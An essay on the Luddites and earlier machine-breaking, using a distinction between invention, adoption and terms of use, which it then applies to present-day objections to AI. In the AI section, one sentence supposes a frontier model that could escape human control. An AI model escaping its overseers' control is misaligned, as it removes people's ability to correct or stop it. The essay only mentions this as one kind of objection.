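# The Luddites' distinction between machines and their use, applied to objections to AI

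## The distinction and the textile trades it came from

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Kevin Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, dates the movement from March 1811 to April 1817, with the most intense period over by 1813. In Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire the Luddites were framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on hand-worked knitting machines. In the West Riding of Yorkshire most of them were croppers, skilled finishers of woollen cloth. In Lancashire and Cheshire cotton weavers were the central group, though colliers and food rioters also took part. All these trades suffered when the war with Napoleon and its blockades closed foreign markets, and after poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 food prices rose while wages fell.

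The Luddites' name came from a story about Ned Ludd. The *Nottingham Review* printed an account of who he was on 20 December 1811, and *20th December 1811* (2011), a post on the Luddite Bicentenary blog, calls it the earliest its author knew of. Ned was an apprentice framework knitter at Anstey, near Leicester, who did not care for the work. His master complained to a magistrate, the magistrate recommended a little whipping, and Ned took a great hammer and demolished the knitting frame. Adrian Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, gives a variant in which someone tells Ned to "square his needles", meaning to adjust the mechanism, and he takes the order literally and flattens it. The newspaper insisted that Ned was a real man. Carl Griffin's essay *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* (2025) also treats the incident as fact and dates it to 1779, but Binfield told the reporter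 of NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) that there is no evidence Ned ever existed. In both versions, Ned's trouble is with his master rather than with knitting machinery as such.

In everyday English, a Luddite is someone who dislikes technology. Merriam-Webster defines the word as "one who is opposed to especially technological change", and Oxford Learner's Dictionaries labels it "disapproving". The word is a common insult in arguments about AI. NPR, for example, quotes the investor David Friedberg dismissing the fear that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea".

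This usage conflicts with what might be called the corrected account. Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* quotes Binfield as saying that the Luddites "were totally fine with machines". The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the movement, told NPR that they hated "not the machinery itself, but the way the machinery was being used." Griffin, writing for scholars, is a little more careful and says that machine-breakers *tended* not to oppose innovation but to challenge what it did to labour and social relations.

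The corrected account is now popular enough that it needs testing too. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, a page about one of the movement's threatening notes, still describes the Luddites as protesting against "new, labour-saving technology". Randall thinks the popular image of blind hostility does the Luddites an injustice, but still names a common resistance to labour-saving technology as the one thing that defines the movement.

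### What "opposing the use" can mean

"Use" is a loose word, so it helps to separate invention, adoption and terms of use. Invention is the making of a new kind of machine. Adoption is the decision to bring that machine into a trade or workplace. The terms of use are the rules under which people then work it, covering what they earn, who may do the job, how good the product has to be, who owns the machine and what rent the owner charges. Adoption and terms of use together make up the application of the machine, which is what the Luddites opposed on the corrected account.

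A worker who objects to how machinery is used may want it out of his trade, or he may accept it and want fair rules for working it. Letters written in Ludd's name in the spring of 1812 made both kinds of demand. One ordered a Yorkshire master to pull his machines down. Another would have let the machinery run, but ordered a hosier, a merchant who gave out knitting work, to pay full price for properly made stockings.

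People who repeat the corrected account usually have the terms of use in mind. Binfield, in the same Smithsonian interview, says that the Luddites wanted machines that made good products, with properly apprenticed and decently paid workers running them. That is a list of terms, with no objection to adoption anywhere in it. (Karl Marx later put the line somewhere else again, between machinery and its use by capital.)

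Asking what change would end an objection sorts these cases better than the word "use" does. If higher pay or a rule about apprentices would end it, the objection was to the terms. If only removing the machine from the trade would end it, the objection was to adoption. If the objector would still oppose the machine's existence after every employer had given it up, the objection was to the invention.

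What workers demanded is better evidence of their objections than which machines they broke. Griffin points out that workers in this period often attacked machines because they were the employer's property, to force concessions on pay, and the machines could be ones they needed. Demands are imperfect evidence too, because people in a dispute ask for more than they expect to get or less than they want, and members of a crowd may want different things.

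### The machines and the skills they replaced

The stocking frame is the clearest illustration. William Lee of Calverton, in Nottinghamshire, invented it in 1589. A hand knitter makes one stitch at a time, but Lee's frame had a hooked needle for every loop in a row, and the knitter laid the thread across all of them together. Thin metal plates then pushed the thread down between the needles to form loops, a bar pressed the hooks shut, and the previous row of stitches slid off over the closed hooks, leaving the new row in its place. The frame replaced the hand knitter's skill. The *Nottingham Review* article about Ned Ludd also includes a legend that Lee built the machine out of resentment because the woman he loved was too busy knitting to listen to him.

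By 1750 England had about 14,000 stocking frames, and by 1811 the machine had been in ordinary use for two centuries. Framework knitting had been a good living for some of that time. The museum project Knitting Together puts the average Nottingham knitter's earnings in 1714 at ten shillings and sixpence for a four-day week. A knitter who smashed an ordinary stocking frame in 1811 was not trying to abolish framework knitting. Lee had invented the frame more than two hundred years earlier, and abandoning it for hand needles would have put the knitters themselves out of work. The remaining possible objection was to the terms on which they used the frames, and they had plenty to complain of there. Randall explains that few of them owned their frames. Most owed a weekly rent whether or not they had produced any stockings, and hosiers paid them by the piece at falling rates.

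The stocking frame is an easy case for the corrected account, perhaps too easy. The knitters could accept it because their own skill was in working it. The hand knitters it had displaced were long dead by then.

The wide frame is harder to fit into the distinction between machines and their use. It was a stocking frame with more needles, and it made a broad flat piece of cloth. On the ordinary frame, a knitter shaped the stocking as he went. With the wide frame, workers cut stockings out of the cloth and sewed them up, and the trade called the cheap result a "cut-up". Shaping was the skilled part of the job, so hosiers could pay less for wide-frame work and give it to women, barely trained apprentices, and "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

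Nottingham's newspapers disagreed about whether the wide frame was a new machine. On 16 November 1811 the *Nottingham Journal* reported that the frame-breakers were destroying almost exclusively one type of frame, "of a new construction", which they expected to injure the trade. Three weeks later the *Nottingham Review* reported that they broke frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were poor and "deceptive to the eye". Both reports come from Randall, who also gives what looks like the explanation. Wide frames, which Knitting Together dates to 1776, had long been used to make pantaloons and other goods without dispute, but their use for stockings was recent.

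A ban on cut-ups would therefore have largely ended this objection, and the wide frames could have gone back to making pantaloons. One could describe such a ban as a rule about quality, which belongs to the terms of use, or equally as keeping the wide frame out of stocking-making, which is a refusal of adoption. Which description fits depends on how narrowly one defines the trade, and the distinction will leave some cases like this unclear.

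Wool was different. After weaving, workers had to raise the loose fibres on the surface of the cloth, the nap, and then cut them level to give a smooth finish. To raise the nap by hand, as an old account in Popular Science Monthly describes it, two men scrubbed the hanging cloth with a cross-handled frame full of teasels, which are prickly seed heads. Then the cropper went over the surface with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds, according to Binfield. Two machines took over these steps:

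- The gig mill raised the nap. Rollers drew the cloth across a turning drum covered in teasels.
- The shearing frame did the cutting. John Harmar, in his patent for one, describes "the shears as used by croppers" riding on a movable frame above a curved board, with a line working the levers that opened and closed them.

The shearing frame hardly changed the tool, but it replaced the strength and judgement of the man holding it. Binfield adds that the machines never matched the quality of hand-cropped cloth, so the croppers could also complain about the product. But Randall thinks shearing frames would have destroyed their trade entirely, and a better rate per piece is little help to someone who has lost his job. One would therefore expect the croppers to object to the frames being adopted at all.

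The power loom mechanized weaving, as Lee's frame had mechanized knitting, but it was driven by steam or water. A weaver lifts some of the lengthwise threads, passes a shuttle carrying the cross thread through the gap, beats the new thread into place and starts again with a different set of threads raised. The handloom weaver made these movements with his hands and feet, usually at home. In a power loom a turning shaft made them, while the worker watched the loom and mended broken threads. Edmund Cartwright built an unsuccessful power loom around 1787, and an attempt to run an improved version in Manchester ended in 1791 when the factory burned down in suspicious circumstances. Randall writes that only by 1811 could manufacturers weave coarse calico on power looms at a profit.

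These power looms were in Lancashire and Cheshire. NPR places them in Nottingham, but the Luddites there broke knitting frames. The error matters because a complaint about cut-up stockings is a poor guide to what cotton weavers wanted. Randall records that the weavers tried and failed to negotiate agreements with manufacturers to restrain the use of power looms. "Restrain" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean fewer looms, no looms, or looms used under agreed conditions.

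### Development, deployment and internal use

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with a piece of text to calculate what should come next. Development is the research, training and testing that produce the model. The parameters start out more or less random. During training, the model predicts the next word in passages from an enormous collection of text, and after each prediction software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with graded results, and tests it.

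After that the parameters normally stay fixed, and the developer can run as many copies as it has computers for. Deployment means putting the model to work for customers or the public, for instance through a website or inside another company's software. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, often before release. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

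Development corresponds to invention and deployment to application, but only roughly. A company whose engineers write code with an unreleased model is inventing and adopting at once. Once a model is on sale, each employer who buys access makes a separate decision to adopt it, on terms the developer may know nothing about.

The sorting question still works for objections to AI. If a translator who now corrects machine drafts at half her old rate would be satisfied with full pay, she objects to the terms of use. A parent who wants chatbots kept out of primary schools objects to adoption there, but may be happy to use one at work. Someone who believes the next frontier model could escape human control wants nobody to train it, and changing the translator's pay or the school's policy would not affect that objection. Friedberg's word would cover all of these people. Another person might accept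 the training of that model on conditions, such as outside testing at each stage. This objection is about rules, as the framework knitters' was, but the rules apply to making the machine, and the textile vocabulary has no ready term for it.

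## Before the Luddites: banned inventions and broken machines, 1550 to 1809

The claim that the Luddites objected to how machines were used, rather than to the machines themselves, is informative only if people did sometimes oppose machines themselves. Several seventeenth-century governments came close when they banned the ribbon loom, regardless of who owned it or what wages the owner paid.

### The ribbon loom

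On an ordinary loom a weaver made one ribbon at a time. The ribbon loom had a row of shuttles, all driven by a single movement. Early versions wove four to six ribbons at once, and later ones wove 40 to 50. Marx writes in *Capital Volume One* that a boy with no experience could run the loom by moving a rod backwards and forwards. A town that allowed the ribbon loom would need far fewer weavers, and they would need little training.

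Marx begins his history of the loom with a story from the abbé Lancellotti, whose book came out in Venice in 1636. Lancellotti writes that Anthony Müller of Danzig had seen an ingenious loom in that city about fifty years earlier. The mayor feared that it would put many people out of work, and he had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. That would be opposition to invention itself, since the mayor got rid of the man who could build more looms.

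The killing is probably a legend. Lancellotti got the story from Müller, who was recalling events from half a century earlier, and the victim is unnamed. Marx thought Lancellotti wrote in 1579, which would put the loom in Danzig around 1529. Since the book was printed in 1636, Lancellotti more likely wrote in 1629, which would date the loom to about 1579. Danzig may well have had such a loom by then, but Müller is the only source for the murder.

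The evidence for the bans is much better. In Leiden, ribbon weavers rioted and complained until the town council banned the ribbon loom. Marx dates the loom's arrival there to 1629, which is probably too late, because the States General, the Dutch national assembly, were already restricting such looms in 1623. Cologne banned the loom in 1676. The emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685, and Emperor Charles VI renewed the ban in 1719. Hamburg's senate ordered the loom burned in public.

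In 1666 someone in Frankfurt asked the city council and then the emperor for permission to set up a ribbon loom, and both refused. These were refusals of adoption, because they stopped people from working the loom and did not punish anyone for inventing it. Still, no wage or apprenticeship rule would have satisfied the emperor, and an imperial ban left an inventor little to do with his machine except take it abroad.

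Other people did take the loom abroad. Around 1670 weavers in Basel rebuilt a design by Emanuel Hoffmann, a wool weaver from Haarlem, and the Historisches Museum Basel credits it with finally giving them the edge over their French competitors. Basel's ribbon weavers worked the loom in their own cottages. When the government of the Spanish Netherlands banned the loom in 1664, it complained that people were smuggling in goods from places that still used it. Saxony banned the loom in 1720 but lifted the ban in 1765 and offered a cash premium for each new one.

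In December 1661, after nearly forty years of restrictions, the Dutch States General took another course and permitted the loom under certain conditions. The argument then shifted from whether anyone could use the loom to the terms of its use.

The guilds, the associations of craftsmen that controlled many urban trades, may not be wholly to blame for the bans. In *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*, a study of this loom, Pfister (2008) accepts that guilds opposed technical change in specific circumstances but thinks the point is "easily overgeneralised".

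In 1675, weavers in Spitalfields, a poor London district with many migrants, spent four days breaking and burning new looms on which one man could reportedly do the work of nearly twenty. Griffin calls this the first major recorded act of machine-breaking. The weavers also marched on Parliament with their employers in 1689 and 1697 to ask for protection, and in 1697 they attacked the headquarters of the East India Company, which controlled imports of raw silk.

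### William Lee and the Queen

England has a more famous story about a ruler who stopped an invention. William Lee showed Elizabeth I his stocking frame and asked for a patent, but she refused because the machine would make beggars of her poor subjects, who lived by knitting. The World Bank retold the story in its 2019 *World Development Report*, and *Why Nations Fail*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, opens a chapter with it.

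Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) traces the sources for the story of Lee's meeting with Elizabeth I. The World Bank cites a history of Leicester, but the quotation is not in the online version. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a village website on which Lee narrates his own life in the first person. The earliest source it finds is a history of the framework knitters that Gravenor Henson, a trade union leader, published in 1831, more than two centuries after the supposed meeting. Henson's informants were old stocking-makers, two of whom had started as apprentices in the reign of Queen Anne, about a hundred years after Elizabeth's death.

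The historian Joan Thirsk found no documentary evidence for the refusal and suspected "a garbled version of the truth", as quoted in Merchants and Mechanics' 2017 review of the book *Why Nations Fail*. An older, less dramatic account comes from Robert Thoroton, the historian of Nottinghamshire, who wrote in 1677 that Lee or his brother James worked the frame before the Queen. The passage, reprinted by the local history site Woodborough's Heritage, goes straight from this performance to Lee's departure overseas.

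The documents show Lee looking for partners and permission to trade. Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024), relying on the historian Negley Harte, dates the first firm reference to him to 6 June 1600, when he signed a partnership agreement with George Brooke, a baron's son. Brooke was executed in 1603 after joining a plot against James I. Lee applied for the freedom of the City of London in 1605, but the aldermen's minutes do not record an answer. In 1609 the Weavers' Company admitted him as a "foreign brother", and he was supposed to pay it £1 for every machine he set up. By 1612 he was in Rouen with a French partner.

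Even in Henson's telling, the Queen does not ban the frame. She declines to spend her own money on "an invention which will tend to their ruin", and she thinks the sole right to make everyone's stockings is too important to give to one man. She says a patent on a machine for silk stockings would have been different, because it would have affected only a few of her subjects. Refusing a patent also leaves other people free to build the machine. By 1644, according to Merchants and Mechanics, London had 400 to 500 stocking frames and Nottinghamshire about 150.

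### Tudor controls

In 1552 Parliament restricted the adoption of textile machinery by outlawing gig mills, on the stated ground that they spoiled the cloth. Clothiers later argued that the law referred to a different machine from the gig mills they used.

Parliament regulated the use of looms but did not object to the looms themselves. An Act of 1555 limited country weavers to two looms each and country clothiers (merchant-manufacturers of cloth) to one. It also barred anyone from setting up as a weaver without a seven-year apprenticeship, a rule Parliament extended in 1563 to the other trades then in existence. Parliament wanted to stop rich clothiers from gathering looms under one roof and hiring cheap, untrained workers to run them.

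The knitting trade got similar rules in a different way, through a charter that Charles II granted to the Framework Knitters' Company in 1663. The charter covered all of England and Wales, and the knitters were still appealing to it in the Luddite years.

### Breaking the employer's machines

Most of the machine-breaking that Griffin records in the hosiery trade was meant to enforce rules of this kind. In the early 1710s London's masters repeatedly broke the regulations on apprentices, and the knitters smashed the masters' frames. This stopped untrained people from working and cost the masters money. By then the trade had used the frame for about a century.

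The trade then moved to the East Midlands, where the quarrel over apprentices continued. In 1776 and 1777 the knitters there formed the Stockingmakers' Association for Mutual Protection, which soon had enough influence in Nottingham to help choose its members of Parliament. When Abel Smith won the seat in October 1778, the association staged a huge procession for him. But its petitions failed, as did a bill to regulate wages and apprentices. Samuel Need, a hosiery entrepreneur who supported innovation in the trade, had given Parliament evidence against the knitters. Crowds wrecked the inside of his houses in Nottingham and Arnold and destroyed some 300 of his frames before soldiers stopped them.

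Although Need liked innovation, the crowd was probably punishing him for the evidence he had given, not attacking new technology. The timing fits that motive, and the crowd wrecked the inside of his house. Knitters from the villages came into Nottingham to protest again in 1779 and 1783, and when soldiers drove them out they broke frames on the way home. In 1788 Parliament made breaking frames punishable by seven to fourteen years' transportation, after rejecting a proposal for the death penalty.

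Workers in other trades also broke equipment during disputes with employers. In October 1717 some 300 weavers at Exeter, angry about attempts to cut piece rates, pulled down clothiers' houses and broke looms. Weavers in Wiltshire and the neighbouring counties spoiled cloth and tools in 1726 and 1727, after the clothiers had cut the rate per cloth and lengthened the cloths. Striking miners at Long Benton, near Newcastle, wrecked the gear at the pithead in 1789. Pumping engines at other collieries were smashed to keep the strike solid, although the miners' jobs depended on them because deep mining was impossible without pumps.

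### Machines that took the work

The spinning jenny, by contrast, did displace people. A spinning wheel normally makes one thread, whereas even the first jennies spun 12 to 18. In late 1768 and early 1769, crowds around Blackburn and Bolton burned these jennies and demolished the houses of weavers who kept them. The resistance did not last, because the cotton industry was expanding so fast that the people displaced by the jennies soon found other work in it. Griffin describes a "grudging acceptance".

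This happened because the supply of other jobs changed. Neither the machine nor the terms of its use had to change. An objection to a machine can therefore end because of changes outside the workshop.

In the late 1770s, larger, powered machines met more bitter opposition. At Birkacre in Lancashire, a crowd attacked the mill of Richard Arkwright, the cotton-spinning entrepreneur. Two of the attackers were shot dead and a third drowned. The crowd returned and destroyed the mill. In Somerset, riots in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies from spreading until the late 1780s.

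The best evidence on why workers resisted some machines and not others comes from the scribbling engine, also known as a carding engine, because it arrived in two regions that had organised the work differently. The engine mechanised the slow hand work of opening up tangled fleece and drawing out the fibres before the wool was spun.

Some people in Yorkshire opposed the scribbling engine in the mid-1780s, but after that people broadly accepted it. Woollen cloth there came largely from small household workshops, under what historians call the Domestic System. A journeyman, a trained worker on wages, did several jobs in the clothier's workshop, so an engine that took over the scribbling left him with the rest of his work.

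In the West Country, scribbling was a specialist occupation for men, and wealthy "gentlemen clothiers" employed them directly. The scribbling engine did all of a scribbler's work. Joseph Phelps met fierce opposition when he introduced one at Bradford-upon-Avon in the spring of 1791, as did the manufacturers who later tried it elsewhere in Wiltshire and in Somerset.

If hostility to machinery as such had been driving events, the two regions should have reacted in much the same way. Their different reactions support the corrected account, but only up to a point. The West Country scribblers wanted to keep the engine out, which is an objection to adoption, and were not asking for a better rate or for properly apprenticed men to mind it. The difference between the regions also had more to do with how they had divided up the work before the engine came than with how anybody used it afterwards.

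Griffin's explanation, the organisation of work, fits the details well, but the evidence can't completely separate it from another cause. Yorkshire's cloth trade was also growing faster than the West Country's, so displaced workers in Yorkshire had better prospects, and the case of the jennies suggests that this matters a good deal.

### Wiltshire in 1802 and the repeal of 1809

Specialists called croppers, or shearmen in the West Country, finished woollen cloth. Conflict over machines in their trade predated the Luddites. Marx wrote that 100,000 unemployed people burned a water-driven shearing machine in 1758, but that number is hard to believe. A crowd destroyed a gig mill at Horningsham, near Frome, in 1767. In 1795 Samuel Cook faced prosecution over an "experimental" gig mill outside Marlborough, but the prosecution failed.

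In April 1802 two clothiers in Warminster introduced gig mills, and their workers walked out. The strike spread to shearmen in other mills, with threats against anyone who stayed at work. The clothiers received threatening letters, and people cut down one clothier's trees and set fire to farm property. Farm labourers refused to help put out the fires. John Jones, who had a new six-storey factory at Staverton, called for soldiers and then brought in shearing frames as well, which Griffin calls provocative. A crowd attacked the factory, but armed guards limited the damage to broken windows.

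The campaign had some success. Wages rose for a time in some places, many of the mills the shearmen opposed stopped work, and gig mills and shearing frames did not spread beyond the keenest innovators' factories for several years. The shearmen objected mainly to the adoption of gig mills, though the rise in wages might suggest a dispute about terms. Their strike began when the gig mills arrived, and they aimed their threats and fires at clothiers who used them.

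Opponents also tried to have gig mills and shearing frames legally declared a nuisance, but they failed to persuade a Wiltshire grand jury of frightened property owners. The Tudor statutes were still law, and the clothiers wanted them repealed. Parliament suspended them in 1803 and renewed the suspension year after year. The Gloucestershire Cloth Weavers' Society, with 3,000 members, instead campaigned to extend the rule against unapprenticed workers to loomshops, where a clothier kept many looms under one roof.

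Lancashire weavers also asked for protection in this period. Over 130,000 people supposedly signed one petition. Griffin calls the parliamentary committee that considered the weavers' grievances in 1808 a "toothless sop". Soldiers broke up mass meetings in St George's Fields, Manchester, killing two weavers by his account, and arrested thirty people. The weavers then won a 20 per cent pay rise with a two-week strike, but lost it when trade slackened in late 1810.

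In 1809 Parliament permanently repealed the woollen statutes, including the ban on gig mills, the limits on looms and the apprenticeship rule. Woollen workers lost their legal controls on the adoption of machines and on the terms of their use at the same time. Griffin calls the repeal "a pivotal moment". Clothiers could now legally install gig mills and hire untrained weavers, and only their workers were left to stop them.

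## What the Luddites broke, spared and demanded, 1811 to 1817

Woollen workers lost their protective laws in 1809, but the first people to break machines in Ned Ludd's name were framework knitters, who believed the law still protected them. They read the charter of 1663 as allowing only stockings knitted to shape and as letting the trade destroy frames that made deceitful goods.

The knitters had several grievances by 1811. Prices for hosiery and lace were falling, and hosiers were cutting piece rates. Randall explains that during the boom after the peace of 1802, people from outside the trade had bought frames to rent out. This increased the number of knitters competing for work, and the knitters accused these owners of being among the first to lower wages. Hosiers were also using more wide frames to make cut-ups.

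### The Midlands in 1811

In February 1811 knitters broke into workshops at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, and took the jack-wires out of frames that were making cut-ups. A frame could not knit without these wires, but an owner who got them back could resume work. Griffin adds that the knitters held the wires hostage in local churches. They would return them if the hosiers paid fair prices, paid in cash instead of goods, employed properly apprenticed men, and stopped using the larger frames for cut-ups.

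Nearly all of this concerns the terms on which the machines were used. The Luddites kept parts of knitting frames safe in a church, which they would hardly have done if they had wanted to get rid of the frames.

The hosiers would not compromise. On 11 March knitters from the surrounding villages gathered in Nottingham to complain to them, and the magistrates called out troops. The crowd left quietly, but later that day some met again at Arnold and broke frames, 50 by Randall's count and 60 by Griffin's. According to an account on Murray State University's website, these were wide frames.

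On 26 March the hosiers condemned the attacks at a public meeting, but they recommended that the whole trade pay the old prices for "full-fashioned" work, meaning stockings shaped on the frame. Griffin records more frame-breaking at Mansfield three days later, and at Bulwell and Radford in mid-April. The attacks then died down for the summer. The hosiers had not promised to withdraw any frames, so the quiet months are good evidence that many knitters mainly wanted the old rates back. But the recommendation did not settle the dispute over cut-ups, and when trade got worse in the autumn, the hosiers used more wide frames and the attacks started again.

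One of the earliest threatening letters signed "Ned Lud" went to a "Mr H" at Bulwell, probably the hosier Edward Hollingworth. The paper is damaged and the spelling is poor, but the writer seems to have told him to pull down the frames, stop paying his workers in goods, or make his stockings in full fashion.

Luddites attacked Hollingworth's house on the night of 10 November. Gunfire from inside drove them off and killed one of them. They regrouped, forced their way in, and smashed the household furniture and all the wide frames, but did not touch the standard frames.

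This raid is often cited as an example of Luddite restraint, and it is a good one, because the men had just seen a friend shot and were angry enough to break up the furniture. By itself, though, it shows only that they hated one kind of frame and not another, which might also be true of people who were simply hostile to a new machine. The letter connects the wide frames to pay and quality.

Later that month the Luddites stopped sparing standard frames. The *Nottingham Journal*, as Randall quotes it, reported on 30 November that they were also breaking frames "employed at reduced prices, and in some instances, those worked by women". Griffin argues that this widened the attacks. It also fits the corrected account better than the Bulwell raid does, because the frame-breakers were now choosing frames by price and by worker, regardless of type. A hosier could have met the rule about women only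 by giving their work to men, so it was not a demand for better pay. Modern admirers of the Luddites' terms seldom mention it.

In late November a group of hosiers in the plain silk trade gave way and paid sixpence more a pair for black silk hose. Their workmen published an address thanking them and listing the firms that had signed. Randall takes the list to mean that the signatories' property would now be safe. Violence fell after another round of talks in December, then rose again once it became clear that many hosiers would ignore whatever the others agreed.

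### The declaration of 1 January 1812

The knitters set out their case most fully in a declaration they issued from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest". Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812* reproduces most of it. The headnote there describes the Luddites as protesting against new machinery in hosiery, but nothing in the declaration supports that description.

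The knitters begin with the law. The charter, they say, empowers them to break frames that make articles "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner". Parliament had made frame-breaking a felony in 1788, but they declare this Act null and void, on the ground that the people who obtained it had deceived Parliament about their motives. They then warn hosiers, lace manufacturers and frame owners that they will destroy all frames making "spurious articles" and all frames that do not pay the prices that masters and workmen have agreed. The particular targets are:

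- Net frames making "single press", a cheap kind of lace, and net frames not working by the rack or paying the price regulated in 1810. The rack was a count of meshes by which the trade measured lace for payment.
- Warp frames, another machine that made lace, if they used single yarn or made a net called "two coarse hole", or if they did not work by the rack and pay the rent and prices regulated in 1809.
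- Plain silk frames whose work did not match its gauge, the measure of how fine the knitting was.
- Frames whose goods did not carry a mark of their quality.
- Frames "of whatsoever description" whose owners did not pay the workmen in coin.

Every item on the list pairs a frame with a fault that the owner could have corrected without getting rid of the frame. The list does not single out wide frames. By the sorting question, every item is an objection to terms. Ned also disowned gangs of "banditti" who robbed people under the pretence of breaking frames.

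The Luddites had reasons to sound lawful in a public declaration, but at least one private threat made the same demand, for a change in what was produced. John Russell, in *The Luddites*, a paper for a Nottinghamshire historical society, prints a letter of 16 February from "Joe Firebrand" to three men named Trevit, Biddles and Bowler. Firebrand threatens to burn down their houses with a mixture of turpentine, tar and gunpowder because they are still making "those bad articles Single Press & 2 Course Warp". He gives them fourteen days to finish the work already on their machines.

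Russell assumes that single press and "two-course hole" were names for the wide frames used for cut-ups, though he admits he is not competent to be sure. He appears to have been wrong, because the knitters apply these terms to lace in their declaration. He also cites a contemporary statement that Luddites broke frames at Kimberley because the man who had them was said to be teaching framework knitting to people without an apprenticeship.

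### Motives and exceptions

The magistrate Robert Baker explained the Luddites' motives in a letter to the Home Office of 6 February 1812, transcribed in the National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* Before the troubles, Baker wrote, a fifth of the frame workers in many places had no work. Some hosiers, "not perhaps of the first reputation", used this to get particular kinds of work done at reduced prices. Hosiers who paid more were then undersold in London, and the arrangements that followed angered the whole body of workmen just as corn became scarce. The frame-breakers targeted hosiers who underpaid and "all frames that facilitated the work by being made wider than the old ones".

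Baker called resentment against the underpaying hosiers "the leading feature up to the present day". He added that the frame-breakers rarely stole, and that after a raid at Clifton someone carefully returned some cloths one of them had taken.

Baker's remark about the wide frames fits less well with the corrected account. He thought the knitters disliked these frames because they made the work easier, and he did not mention bad stockings. The Duke of Newcastle had written in November that a newly invented machine let manufacturers employ women where they had employed men. Both men were well placed to observe the dispute and saw an objection to saving labour, but the knitters themselves complained of fraud. Both explanations may be right. The charter gave the knitters a claim against deceitful goods but none against fast machines, so they had good reason to argue about quality even if they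 also feared for their jobs.

Baker admitted that there had been attacks "for which no motive can be traced". The attack on George Ball, a framework knitter at Lenton, near Nottingham, in January 1812 may have been one of these. Masked men with pistols, hammers and clubs beat him and broke five stocking frames in his workshop. The poster offering a reward lists four of Ball's own and one belonging to the hosier Francis Braithwaite, though the National Archives' caption gives three. According to the poster, all five were working at the full price. Ball's workmen certified that neither he nor Braithwaite had ever "abated" them, meaning cut their rates, and that they had never had reason to complain.

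Braithwaite was paying £125 of the £200 reward and employed the frames, so the workmen had some reason to sign whatever he gave them. Their certificate also does not cover everything the knitters objected to, since a man could pay the full price and still employ colts. But if the certificate is true, the Luddites, or people using their methods, broke frames whose owners had met the central demand, so obeying the declaration did not guarantee safety. The raiders may have been misinformed or had a private grudge.

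The quarrel over pay could lead to violence even when no machine was involved. In April 1812, when frame-breaking had mostly stopped, two men shot and wounded William Trentham, a Nottingham hosier, and nobody was ever arrested. Trentham was said to have cut the wages of two women and, when they complained, told them to "tell Ned Ludd".

### Yorkshire

The croppers of the West Riding wanted shearing frames out of their trade. They had no charter to appeal to and, since 1809, no statute. In January 1812 magistrates heard that croppers in Leeds had met with their faces blackened, carrying hammers, and resolved to smash the frames spreading through the district. On 22 February about a hundred men broke the frames in dressing shops at Marsh and Crosland Moor, near Huddersfield.

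John Sykes, a servant to the cloth-dresser William Cotton, described a raid of this kind at Linthwaite in a sworn statement, which the National Archives also transcribes. Between one and two in the morning on 6 March, at least thirty people with blackened or disguised faces knocked at the door and asked for guns, ammunition and the master. They then took a pound of candles to see by and broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine. Before leaving, their apparent leader threatened to destroy the place with explosives if they returned and "found any machinery set up".

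The broken shears are puzzling, because shears were the cropper's own tool. But shearing frames also carried shears, so the raiders may have been breaking the ones that Cotton had fitted to machines or meant to fit. A raid on James Brook at Honley makes this more likely. Brook had recently bought a shearing frame and, fearing a raid, had taken it apart. The Luddites smashed it anyway and left all his other shears undamaged. They did not mind him running a dressing shop as long as people did the cutting by hand.

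The commander at Linthwaite did not ask what Cotton paid. The man who wrote to Mr Smith, a "Shearing Frame Holder" near Holmfirth, did not ask about pay either. Signing as clerk to the General of the Army of Redressers, he ordered Smith to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" by the end of the following week, or three hundred men would come to destroy them and burn his buildings too. Raiders later smashed the frames in a workshop that probably belonged to the same Smith.

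Modern defenders of the Luddites often quote a phrase from this letter to show that the Luddites opposed only machinery that did harm. In the full text, which Binfield prints in his edition, the writer vows to fight on until the House of Commons passes an Act "to put down all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", that is, to the common people.

In the Yorkshire letter ordering a man named Smith to remove his machines, "hurtful" describes the machinery itself, though the word does imply that some machinery is harmless. The writer wants the machinery put down by force or by statute, and does not offer to leave the frames standing if Smith pays more or hires apprenticed croppers. He opposes adopting the machines at all, so his words are poor evidence that Luddites only wanted fairer terms, a claim that fits Yorkshire worse than any other Luddite region.

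The letter's writer also told Smith that the immediate cause of the rising was the Prince Regent's decision to keep the existing ministers in office, which "left us no hopes of any Change for the better".

Some Yorkshire raiders destroyed goods made on the frames as well as the frames. In Leeds they entered the workshop of Dickinson, Carr and Shand and tore up eighteen pieces of fine machine-dressed cloth.

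By early April most of the small master dressers around Huddersfield had taken their frames down or had them smashed. Many had bought the machines reluctantly, because hand finishing cost much more and they were losing customers in the depression. Without the frames, they faced the same problem again for as long as the big mills kept theirs. Randall calls this the croppers' dilemma. An objection to adoption could succeed in one workshop after another and still fail if a few large firms held out.

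The Luddites attacked those firms next. On 9 April a crowd of about three hundred destroyed frames, shears and cloth at Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury, doing about £700 of damage. Three nights later William Cartwright and a guard of soldiers fought off an attack on his fortified mill at Rawfolds, and two attackers died of their wounds. Some of the croppers then decided to kill the owners. They shot at Cartwright and missed, and in late April they murdered William Horsfall, who had invested heavily in dressing machinery at his mill in Marsden.

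Even at this stage, a general hatred of machines is hard to find. An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, cites reports of 1812 that the Yorkshire crowds concentrated almost entirely on the parts of buildings that held shearing frames and gig mills. The main contrary evidence comes from agriculture. On the nights of 10 and 11 May someone burned two threshing machines, at Soothill and Birstall, and people at the time suspected discontented croppers. Griffin notes that there is no definite evidence of who did it.

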